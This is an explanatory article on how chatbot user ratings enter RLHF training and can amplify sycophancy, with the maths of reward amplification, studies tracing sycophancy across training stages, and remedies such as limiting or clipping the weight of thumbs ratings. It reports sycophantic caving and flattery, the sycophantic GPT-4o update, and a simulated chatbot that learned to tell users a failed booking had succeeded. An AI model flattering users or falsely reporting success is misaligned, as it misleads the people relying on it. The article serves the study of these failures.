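# Feedback designs that keep user ratings from rewarding people-pleasing in chatbots

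## How user ratings become part of a chatbot's training

Companies that run chatbots, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, train them partly on users' reactions. A user clicks a thumbs-up under an answer, picks the better of two drafts, or writes back that the answer was wrong, and the company can use that reaction to train the next version of the model. These judgements by users of a deployed product are called *production ratings*. They help developers find where a chatbot fails people, but they have a known bias, because users sometimes rate agreement and flattery above accuracy. A model that learns from these ratings can learn to please users when it ought to correct them, which researchers call sycophancy. Developers and academics have proposed designs that keep the ratings and weaken the bias, each acting on a particular part of the training process.

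### The stages of training

Training begins with *pretraining*, in which the developer trains the model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early on, the model fills the gap almost at random. After many millions of sentences, it has learned that "right", "around" and "back" are all likely. The pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it doesn't consistently answer questions.

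*Supervised fine-tuning* teaches the model that habit. The developer collects prompts with good answers, written by people or by existing models, and trains the model to produce similar answers. The model still learns by predicting the next word, but on a much narrower set of examples.

In the last stage, the model writes its own answers and receives scores for them. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely. Each score is called a *reward signal*, and developers usually combine several in a weighted sum. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what the company's signals measure: whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it.

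The weights given to correctness and user liking can decide which answers the model learns to give. Suppose an accurate answer scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.2 for liking, while a more flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.8. If correctness has a weight of 0.8 and liking a weight of 0.2, the accurate answer scores higher overall, 0.76 to 0.64. With equal weights, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.55.

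A computer can check some qualities directly, such as whether code passes its tests. Tone and helpfulness have no such check, so developers train a *reward model* to predict which answer people would prefer. In the standard recipe, which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, summarise, people look at two answers to the same prompt and choose one. The reward model gives each answer a score $r$, and the difference between the scores sets the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B:

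$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r(A) - r(B))$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and two points about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to best fit the recorded choices, and reinforcement learning then uses the scores as a reward. Developers normally add a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model, because training on reward alone can damage other qualities, even grammar. A lighter penalty means higher *optimisation pressure*, where training pushes the model harder towards whatever scores well.

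Developers now also generate training data from written specifications of how the model should behave. Human feedback still has a central role, according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Anthropic.

### What users supply, and how it becomes data

Paid annotators produced most of the comparisons in the standard recipe. Production ratings come from users, in four main forms.

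Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are the simplest kind of rating. Each click records a prompt, an answer and a single mark, good or bad. A click also allows OpenAI to train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar rule for its commercial products, under which Anthropic can store the conversation for up to five years. A developer can train on the marks directly, or train a reward model to predict them. The part of the reward that comes from these clicks is called the *thumbs signal*. OpenAI added one in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic.

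Users' choices between two answers can train a reward model without being converted first. Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, shows visitors answers from two anonymous models and asks them to rank the two. OpenAI collects side-by-side preferences from ChatGPT users when it tests a new version on a small group.

Users often judge a chatbot's answers in their follow-up messages without being asked to. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts this feedback into praise and four kinds of complaint: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, and asking for missing information. A second model can use such a message to label the answer before it. The labelling instructions in *Learning through Discernment* (2026) allow scores of 100 (exactly right), 80 (acceptable), 20 (needs adjusting) and 0 (wrong), and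 leave silence, sarcasm and thanks for mere effort unscored.

A developer can also use what the complaint says. Liu and colleagues gave a stronger model the original answer and the user's complaint, had it write a better answer, and used the results for fine-tuning. This helped on short test questions written by people but not on longer, more complex ones. Praise was a poor guide in their data. Some of it came from users congratulating a model for complying with a request it should have refused.

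The most indirect feedback comes from usage patterns, such as whether people accept a suggestion, keep talking, or return the next month. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, point out that acceptance rates suit autocomplete better than conversation, and that retention shows a user's dissatisfaction late and without the reason. Companies mostly use such figures to compare candidate models before release. User approval can therefore affect the choice of model as well as its training, since a version that people enjoy more is more likely to be released, whatever signals it was trained on.

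### Why thumbs need a different method from comparisons

The formula for a reward model uses the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so the effect of the prompt itself, such as an irritating subject, cancels out. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are *unpaired*. If one person likes a cake recipe and another dislikes an explanation of a tax form, subtracting one score from the other would mix the quality of the answers with people's feelings about the subjects.

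Ethayarajh and colleagues designed Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation (KTO) for this kind of data. KTO takes one rated answer at a time, measures how much this stage of training has changed the model's probability of producing it, and compares that change with a reference point, the average change across the answers the model might give. Training pushes the change above the reference point if the user liked the answer and below it if the user disliked it. The push fades once the probability has moved a long way in the intended direction.

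KTO is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more strongly than gains. KTO therefore has separate weights for liked and disliked answers, so a thumbs-down can count for more than a thumbs-up. However, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists 1.0 as the default for both weights.

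In tests on models of 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, KTO did as well as or better than direct preference optimisation, a leading method that needs pairs of responses. It kept up even with as many as 90% of the liked examples missing, which is useful where complaints can outnumber praise. KTO removes the need for pairs, but if users reward agreement, it will teach agreement as efficiently as it teaches anything else. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used KTO to train models on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They traced the resulting harmful behaviour to the imperfect feedback, which they would expect to cause trouble under any training method.

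### What counts as sycophancy

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. For example, a user asks which planet is the hottest, and the chatbot correctly answers Venus. The user replies, without evidence, that it is surely Mercury, and the chatbot apologises and agrees.

People-pleasing can be less obvious in personal advice. For example, a user plans to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant after one excellent dinner there. The chatbot praises the user's courage and instinct but never mentions that the money could be lost. Each sentence in the reply may be defensible, but leaving out the risk makes the advice bad.

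Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose a test that covers both examples. An answer is sycophantic only if the user has expressed a belief, preference or self-image, the answer shifts towards it, and the shift makes the answer less honest or accurate or leaves out a needed correction. Sympathising with a grieving user, agreeing with a user who is right, and changing an answer because the user has produced new evidence therefore do not count as sycophancy. The third condition is the hard one to judge in practice, particularly where a question has no agreed answer.

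### Rating bias and the other faults of ratings

*Rating bias*, the tendency to score an answer higher because it agrees with the rater, is the flaw in user ratings that leads towards sycophancy. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured it with four versions of one model that differed only in their standing instructions. An "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer on factual questions, this version was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for a strongly sycophantic one.

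Just under 400 people then each used one version, either to discuss policy questions or to get feedback on emails they had written. They rated the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. The versions told to flatter users got no higher ratings than the ordinary model, which already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark. In this study, people marked down disagreement more clearly than they rewarded extra flattery. The ratings came from questionnaires filled in by paid participants, so they only approximate thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

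Sharma and colleagues sampled more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude and found above-average thumbs-up rates for conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. That category is wider than sycophancy, each rating covers a whole conversation, and the data cannot show how the same users would have rated a franker answer. Users can only mark down harm they have noticed, and the results are consistent with this. Thumbs-up rates stayed above average where users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, but fell well below average where users had acted on the chatbot's words, cases that often included expressions of regret.

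Training on such ratings creates *approval pressure*, a push towards responses that earn good ratings, whether or not they serve the user. Ratings have other faults, and fixing one of those may not reduce approval pressure.

Few users rate a chatbot's responses. Nam and colleagues studied 372 developers using a coding assistant inside Google and found that they gave thumbs ratings on about 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations. The tone of follow-up messages gave a usable signal on about 8% of turns, nearly all of it negative. Having so few ratings makes the data noisy but does not bias it toward flattery.

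The few users who do rate are also unusual, because people tend to click when something has delighted them or, more often, when something has broken. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system that looked 34% satisfactory from its raw ratings and 83% satisfactory after correction for who had responded. The paper's own method estimates quality for each topic and weights the topics by their share of all conversations. In simulations, its estimates were off by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with 25 to 43 for a plain average. But "quality" here means that a person would have rated the answer satisfactory, so even a perfect correction would recover the average user's opinion, including any fondness for being agreed with.

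Finally, users cannot see everything the model did. In one of the simulations by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot tried to book a ticket, but its tool returned an error that the user could not see. Models trained on the simulated user's ratings learned to report that the booking had gone through, which would fool even a user who doesn't like flattery.

### Why developers use ratings anyway

Production ratings cost the developer nothing, and they come from the tasks people actually bring to the product. Users rate few answers, but the total is still large. For example, if 500 million weekly users each sent just one message and 0.6% of the answers were rated, the developer would receive three million ratings a week.

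Many of those ratings are also accurate. In its account of the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI still held that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". Older data from Meta support this. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), crowdworkers judged a chatbot's messages to be good much less often when users had disliked them. Users said about 86% of their thumbs-downs were for nonsensical or off-topic replies. Current chatbots produce nonsense far less often, so a larger share of thumbs-downs probably now reflects users' tastes or whether the chatbot agreed with them.

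Users can also catch errors that automated judges miss. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted mistakes in good answers and asked models to repair them, with and without a simulated user's complaint. The complaint raised the repair rate from 86.3% to 95.6% for a large model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for a small one. With complaints from real conversations, the rates rose from 70% to 89% and from 26% to 53%, although the automated check used for these figures agreed only weakly with a human reviewer. The researchers then took the real cases in which only the version with feedback fixed the problem and asked a strong model to judge both versions. It preferred the repaired answer in only 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's. A developer who discarded user feedback and relied on model judges would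 lose some of these corrections.

### Where a designer can intervene

Between the user's reaction and the updated model, a designer can change several things:

- How much a rating counts. The developer can reduce the weight of the thumbs signal in the total reward, or limit what it can contribute.
- What comes off the reward. An *agreement penalty* subtracts an amount when an answer endorses a user's false belief.
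- Who does the rating. An *independent rater* is a person or model that judges the answer without being the user who received it, and so has less of a stake in hearing agreement.
- Who may overrule the rating. A *veto model* checks rated conversations and removes those it judges harmful from the training data, however pleased the user was.
- When the judgement happens. An *immediate rating* comes at the end of the conversation, before anyone knows how the advice turned out. A *hindsight rating* comes after the rater has seen real or simulated consequences. An *outcome signal* replaces opinion with a record of what happened next, such as whether a programmer kept the suggested code.
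- What the system does to the user. A chatbot can earn better ratings by changing what people want, an effect known as *induced preference shift*, and a designer can try to estimate that change and penalise it.

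## How a small bias in ratings grows into people-pleasing

If users choose the agreeable answer 55% of the time, a model trained on their ratings can end up agreeing far more often than that, because reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) keeps moving probability towards whatever scores higher. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this happens and by how much in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They considered prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and sorted the possible answers into those that endorse the belief and those that correct it.

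### How training reweights the answers

When reinforcement learning begins, the model already has some probability of giving each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Shapira and colleagues call these probabilities the *base policy*. In practice the base policy is usually the model as supervised fine-tuning left it. If training maximises reward and pays the usual penalty for drifting, the ideal end result is

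$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $\beta$ is the optimisation pressure, and $Z$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the base policy's answers. Dividing by $Z$ makes the new probabilities add up to one. Training multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Real training algorithms only approximate this result.

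Suppose 20% of the base policy's answers agree with a user's false belief and 80% correct it. Agreeing answers earn a reward of 1 and correcting answers earn 0. At $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the agreeing share by $e^1 = 2.718$ and the correcting share by $e^0 = 1$, which gives 0.544 and 0.800. These add up to 1.344, so agreeing answers now make up 0.544 / 1.344, or about 40%, of all answers.

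| Optimisation pressure | Agreeing answers, 0.2 × e^β | Correcting answers | Share that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 20% |
| β = 1 | 0.544 | 0.800 | 40% |
| β = 2 | 1.478 | 0.800 | 65% |
| β = 4 | 10.920 | 0.800 | 93% |

The pressure changes from row to row with the same raters' judgements. A one-point lead, or a 73% preference for agreement, is not a small bias. But the formula depends only on the product of $\beta$ and the reward, so a smaller lead has the same effect at a larger $\beta$. If raters choose agreement 55% of the time, the lead is about 0.2 points, which at $\beta = 10$ also takes agreement from 20% to 65%.

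Shapira and colleagues' Theorem 1 states the change for any rewards. Let $A$ be 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correcting one. Agreement then rises by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\left(A,\; e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}$$

where the covariance runs over the base policy's answers. It is positive when agreeing answers carry more weight on average than correcting ones. In the example at $\beta = 1$, the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × (2.718 − 1) = 0.275. Dividing by 1.344 gives a rise of about 20 percentage points, as before.

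Under light pressure the result becomes simpler (Theorem 2). If $p$ is the share of base answers that agree, the rise is roughly

$$\beta \times p(1-p) \times \Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the *mean reward gap*, the average reward of agreeing answers minus the average reward of correcting ones. The factor $p(1-p)$ means that a model which hardly ever agrees with false beliefs gives training little to amplify. If only 1% of the base answers agreed, a one-point gap at $\beta = 2$ would raise agreement to 7%. The state in which supervised fine-tuning leaves the model therefore matters a good deal for what ratings can do to it later.

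Under heavy pressure, the gap in average scores can mislead because a few very high-scoring answers dominate. In the 20% example, suppose one in twenty correcting answers is good enough to earn 3 points. Agreeing answers still score much higher on average. Agreement rises to 26% at $\beta = 1$ but falls to 8% at $\beta = 2$, where the excellent corrections outweigh all other answers. A few unusually charming false answers can take over in the same way.

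Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by drawing $N$ answers and keeping the one with the highest score. For this *best-of-N* selection, Theorem 3 gives a matching covariance, in which each answer's weight depends on its rank among the model's own answers and $N$ takes the place of $\beta$. If every agreeing answer outscored every correcting one, best-of-four would return an agreeing answer whenever any of the four drafts agreed. If 20% of the model's drafts agree, that happens 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, of the time.

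### From raters' choices to the reward gap

In this theory, the gap comes only from raters' comparisons of an agreeing answer with a correcting one. When both answers agree with the user, the reward model can learn which flattery people like best, but not whether they prefer flattery to correction.

For each mixed pair, Shapira and colleagues convert the probability that raters choose the agreeing answer into log-odds, the lead in score that the reward model's formula would need to produce that probability. The log-odds are negative when raters prefer the correction. By Theorem 4, if the raters' choices fit the reward model's formula exactly, the mean reward gap is positive if and only if the average log-odds over all mixed pairs is positive.

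Real choices don't fit the reward model exactly, so Theorem 5 deducts an amount that grows with the model's average error on mixed pairs. If that error is 2 percentage points and all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, the deduction is 0.22. The gap is still guaranteed to be positive if raters choose the agreeing answer 56% of the time.

However, agreement can win a slim majority of comparisons and still earn less reward than correction. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat the correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is plainly dangerous and wins only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds of winning are slightly negative (−0.09), so its average reward is lower. Raters who strongly reject the worst agreeing answers can offset a mild preference for agreement in the rest.

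*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study by Meta, graded how far each answer validated the user in three public collections of human comparisons and found that raters favored the more agreeable answers in all three. On Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on answers to their own prompts, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 28.4% of the time and the less agreeable one 19.8% of the time, a difference of 8.6 points; the rest were ties. The difference was 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers imagined themselves as the user, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which sampled people in five countries.

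Much of this preference is harmless, because users are often right. It is more worrying that Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points on moral and interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid. Community Alignment's raters leaned the other way by 2.3 points, so the bias varies with who is rating and under what instructions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that it is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers.

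The Arena figures give a rough idea of how ordinary votes would affect agreement under the formula. Excluding ties, voters chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.36 points. In the 20% example, that gap would raise agreement to 34% at $\beta = 2$ and 60% at $\beta = 5$. This is only an illustration, because the Arena figure mixes true and false claims and "more agreeable" covers many degrees of agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the labels but did not train a model on them.

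### Tests on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. In one example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guesses that it can. The researchers generated 128 answers to each prompt with the same model, instructing it to support the user's view for half of them and to put accuracy first for the other half. They then scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

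On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the 64 agreeing answers had a higher average reward than the 64 correcting ones. The share was similar for all three reward models, which ranged from 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. On most prompts, the correcting answers had the higher average. Some of the gap in reward may reflect style, because a model instructed to be supportive writes more warmly and hedges less, and the researchers did not control for length or tone.

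The reward models in this test were small, and better ones make the error less often, though not reliably. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports how often reward models identified the right answer but switched to a wrong one when the user suggested it. A model built on DeBERTa, an older and smaller design that Shapira and colleagues also used, switched on 55% of questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test. Two 8-billion-parameter models from Skywork switched on 22% and 24%, but a third model of that size, from the Allen Institute for AI, switched on 50% of MMLU questions and 76% of school maths problems.

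Shapira and colleagues then checked whether the gap predicts the effect of optimisation. They split the prompts by whether the gap favoured agreement or correction, then used the reward model to pick the best of $N$ answers from a different model. As $N$ grew, the chosen answers became more sycophantic where the gap favoured agreement and less sycophantic where it favoured correction. Some effect in this direction was nearly guaranteed mathematically, because the same reward model defined the two groups and picked the answers. But the test also shows that a gap measured on one model's staged answers carries over to answers another model gives unprompted. That second model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than at its supervised starting point, as the theory would predict if gaps favouring agreement dominated.

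### Sycophancy that comes before preference training

The evidence above shows that biased ratings can make a model more sycophantic, but two studies from late 2026 suggest that they don't account for most of the sycophancy in real models. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested SmolLM3 from Hugging Face and OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 from the Allen Institute for AI, three families of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training.

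The researchers measured sycophancy with three tests. *SycEval* counts how often a model abandons a correct answer to a maths or medical question when a user disputes it. An opinion test counts how often a model sides with views the user has just expressed, where 50% would be neutral. *ELEPHANT* measures social sycophancy, such as validating a user or accepting a doubtful premise in a request for advice.

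| Test and model | Pretrained | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval, SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| SycEval, OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| SycEval, Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Opinion, SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| Opinion, OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| Opinion, Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| ELEPHANT, SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
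| ELEPHANT, OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| ELEPHANT, Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

In every row, the supervised model already scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained model. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. One of the largest later increases came in OLMo 3's final training stage, which used no preferences and rewarded answers a computer can check. The model's opinion score rose from 81.8% to 93.5% during that stage.

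Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activations associated with agreeing, confirmed that shifting the activations along it changed the model's behaviour, and measured how strongly each dataset activated it. Supervised and preference examples scored about the same on average, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many supervised examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each model family were all supervised. These scores can only suggest what caused the sycophancy. In all three families, the preferred answers also scored higher than the rejected ones, as Shapira and colleagues' mechanism requires.

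Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, broke sycophancy down more finely. They tested 13 versions of models from five lineages on multiple-choice questions with an added claim, such as "I think the answer is B". They used the probabilities of the answer letters to measure how strongly a model favoured its own answer and how far the claim shifted it.

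Every pretrained model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and gave a professor's claim more weight than one from a stranger who is usually wrong. In 196 of 200 comparisons, the released model ranked two kinds of claim in the same order as the pretrained model it came from. But later training widened the lead of the model's preferred answer by a factor of two to twenty, so a released model may change its answer less often even though the claim affects it just as much.

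The result was different when the user objected after the answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The pretrained models mostly kept their answers. The released models dropped correct answers more than half the time when they had low confidence in them, and 6 to 52% of the time when they were most confident. This tendency was already present after supervised fine-tuning. In the Tülu 3 lineage it was strongest in the supervised model and preference training reduced it, while in OLMo 2 it grew at each stage.

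### Why studies of the same model disagree

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a much larger effect of preference training in OLMo 3. They asked 1,000 questions that every model in the study could answer, then had a user dispute the answers. The model abandoned 12% of its correct answers after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after preference training. The SycEval score for the same two versions rose only from 60.5% to 63.8%.

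The tests provoke different behaviour. Every SycEval rebuttal gives a wrong answer, some cite an invented paper to support it, and half come before the model has answered. SycEval is therefore partly a test of deference to claims, which Yao and colleagues traced to pretraining, so models start with high scores on it. Blank and colleagues always objected after the model had answered, and most of their objections only expressed doubt. Their test isolates the habit of giving way, which pretrained models mostly lack. The three studies agree that preference training slightly reduced this habit in Tülu 3.

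Blank and colleagues also showed that people-pleasing can grow without biased raters. In half of OLMo 3's preference data, an answer from a large model is labelled as better than one from a much smaller model. Only 11 of about 260,000 examples in the full set have a user correcting a fact, and the model doesn't cave in any of them. The preferred answers agreed with the user slightly less often than the rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). When just one of the two answers endorsed a user's false premise, it was preferred only 10.6% of the time.

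The large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one, and the trained model picked up that difference from thousands of ordinary answers. Swapping the labels, so that the small model's answers counted as better, cut the rate to 0.6%. KTO, a method for unpaired ratings such as thumbs up or down, raised sycophancy at least as much as direct preference optimisation did. Filtering out up to 60,000 of the most suspicious examples barely helped.

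Theorem 1 still holds here, since agreement can go together with whatever the training rewards. But the link back to the raters fails, because Theorems 4 and 5 assume a reward model flexible enough to score each prompt on its own evidence, whereas a real model applies what it learned from one kind of prompt to another. The same thing could happen with users' side-by-side choices. If people prefer a more capable version of a chatbot that also gives in more easily, training on those choices might pass on both traits, even if nobody rewarded giving in.

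### What the open models were trained on

None of this evidence measures the effect of production ratings directly, and the preference data for at least two of the three families Yang and colleagues traced contained no such ratings. *Tulu 3* (2024) used GPT-4o to score each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) estimates that this labelling cost about $10,000. *Olmo 3* (2025) combined the large-model and small-model pairs with pairs judged by another GPT model. Yao and colleagues' other lineages include Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. They had only a pretrained and a released version of each of these, so they could not isolate the effect of preference training.

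A judge told to reward honesty may well score responses that correct the user above those that agree. That would explain why preference training made Tülu 3 slightly less likely to give way, though nobody has tested this. Thumbs ratings from users who enjoy agreement could have the opposite effect. The stage-tracing studies show that a model can become sycophantic without any user ratings in its preference data, but they can't show how much thumbs ratings would add.

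Ratings may also have had an influence earlier, during supervised training. Much of the supervised data in these recipes consists of answers from stronger commercial models that had already gone through preference training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot trace this influence. If GPT-4o learned from its users to flatter and then wrote examples for a smaller model, the smaller model's sycophancy would appear at the supervised stage.

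### How much better feedback could remove

Fixing the preference stage would remove little of the open models' people-pleasing on Yang and colleagues' tests. That stage raised scores by an average of 0.3 points across all nine cases, and by at most 7.2 points, to 92%. On Blank and colleagues' narrower test, the stage accounted for 20 of the 32 points, but that rise came from the choice of which models wrote the answers, so better user ratings could not have prevented it.

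Feedback can also reduce sycophancy that came from earlier training stages, so a good design can remove more than ratings added. In the worked example, removing the bias altogether would keep agreement at its starting 20%, which is also the aim of the agreement penalty that Shapira and colleagues derive. Feedback that gave corrections a one-point lead would cut agreement to about 3% at $\beta = 2$. Blank and colleagues' experiment with swapped labels shows that a fall of this size is possible in a real model, but it involved training the model to favour a much weaker model's answers, which would not produce a useful model.

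Changing how ratings work can't fix every cause of people-pleasing. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a short profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average across 14 models, with no further training. Assistants that remember their users would need a separate remedy for this effect.

For a chatbot that does learn from thumbs ratings, the share of people-pleasing that could be removed depends on the size of the reward gap, the weight of the thumbs signal and the optimisation pressure. Developers seldom publish these details. GPT-4o's sycophantic update in April 2025 suggests that the share can be large enough for users to notice within days. A company could measure it by training the same model with and without the thumbs signal and comparing how often each version endorses a false belief. None of these studies could make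 that comparison.

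## Limiting the weight of thumbs ratings

OpenAI started releasing an updated GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could tell something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI later wrote that the model had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions.

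The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory and fresher data. One change added users' thumbs ratings to the reward. According to OpenAI, the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company did not say what that primary signal measured.

OpenAI called this an "early assessment". It said that each change "may have played a part" and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It also said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that memory does so broadly. On this account, thumbs ratings probably contributed, but OpenAI published no comparison of the same model with and without the thumbs signal, so the size of their effect is unclear.

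OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from a few days earlier, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It also mentioned that the company already used thumbs ratings to teach its models how to apply its published behaviour rules. The new part of the April update seems to have been the separate reward signal, although some commentators took the update to be OpenAI's first use of thumbs data in training.

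### What a small weight can and cannot do

The obvious remedy is to give thumbs ratings less weight. Suppose a developer scores each answer as

$$r = q + w \times t$$

where $q$ is the quality signal, $t$ is the thumbs signal and $w$ is the weight on thumbs. Under the reweighting formula that Shapira and colleagues use, training shifts the log-odds of an agreeing answer by

$$\beta \times (\Delta q + w \times \Delta t)$$

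Here $\Delta q$ and $\Delta t$ are the agreeing answer's score minus the correcting answer's score on each signal, so a negative value means the agreeing answer scored lower.

The example assumes an optimisation pressure of $\beta = 10$ and a model that agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time before training. Users like agreement, so the agreeing answer scores 1 higher on thumbs ratings. The table shows the share of agreeing answers after training, first when the agreeing answer scores 0.1 lower on the quality signal, and then when both answers score the same on it.

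| Weight on thumbs | Quality signal marks agreement down by 0.1 | Quality signal scores both answers the same |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 13% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 65% |

When the quality signal penalises agreement, a thumbs weight of 0.05 leaves the model less sycophantic than before training, while a weight of 0.2 doubles its agreement. The break-even weight is 0.1, the quality penalty divided by the thumbs advantage. Harder training doesn't change the break-even weight, but it increases the effect of setting the weight above or below it. At $\beta = 20$, a weight of 0.05 cuts agreement to 8% and a weight of 0.2 raises it to 65%.

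If the quality signal scores both answers the same, any positive weight on thumbs ratings raises agreement. Keeping the rise under one percentage point would take a weight of about 0.006, which is close to ignoring the ratings. Limiting the weight therefore works only where another signal scores the agreeing answer lower. That is plausible for school maths, but much less so for advice about a friend's restaurant or feedback on a poem, where no automatic check exists and a reward model may share the users' tastes.

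A low weight also weakens useful complaints exactly as much as it weakens praise for flattery. Suppose 20% of answers contain a fault that users dislike and the quality signal misses, such as a broken booking link, and that these answers score 1 lower on thumbs. A weight of 0.2 would cut the faulty share to 3%, but a weight of 0.05 would cut it only to 13%.

By the same arithmetic, changes that look fine separately could go wrong together. Suppose three changes each give agreeing answers an extra 0.04 of reward, while the quality signal lowers their reward by 0.1. With none of the changes, training brings agreement down to 8%. With any one of them it ends at 12%, and with all three at 23%, above the model's starting level of 20%. A developer who tested them one at a time would see only a small increase in agreement each time and might accept it. OpenAI has not said whether its changes combined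 in this way, and two of them (memory and fresher data) may not have been reward signals.

### Clipping and diminishing returns

A *clip* puts a floor and a ceiling on a signal. A thumbs click has only two values, but a reward model that predicts clicks can give scores with no fixed limit, and reinforcement learning tends to find answers that score far above any that users rated. If the clip keeps the thumbs score within a range of width $R$, the thumbs signal can multiply the odds of one answer over another by at most $e^{\beta w R}$. With $\beta = 10$, $w = 0.05$ and $R = 1$, the maximum factor is 1.65.

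This protects against extreme scores but not against an ordinary, steady preference for agreement, which falls within the range. The 1.65 in this example is the same factor that raised agreement from 20% to 29% in the table.

A smoother method makes extra reward worth less and less. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, compare each answer with a reference answer that is already good enough, and replace the raw score $r$ with

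$$u = \log \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

Well below the reference, $u$ rises almost one-for-one with $r$. Above the reference, it flattens out and never exceeds zero. Suppose people would prefer one answer to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With raw scores and $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the better answer's probability relative to the other's by about ten, although hardly anyone could tell the two apart. With the transformed scores, it multiplies that ratio by 1.01.

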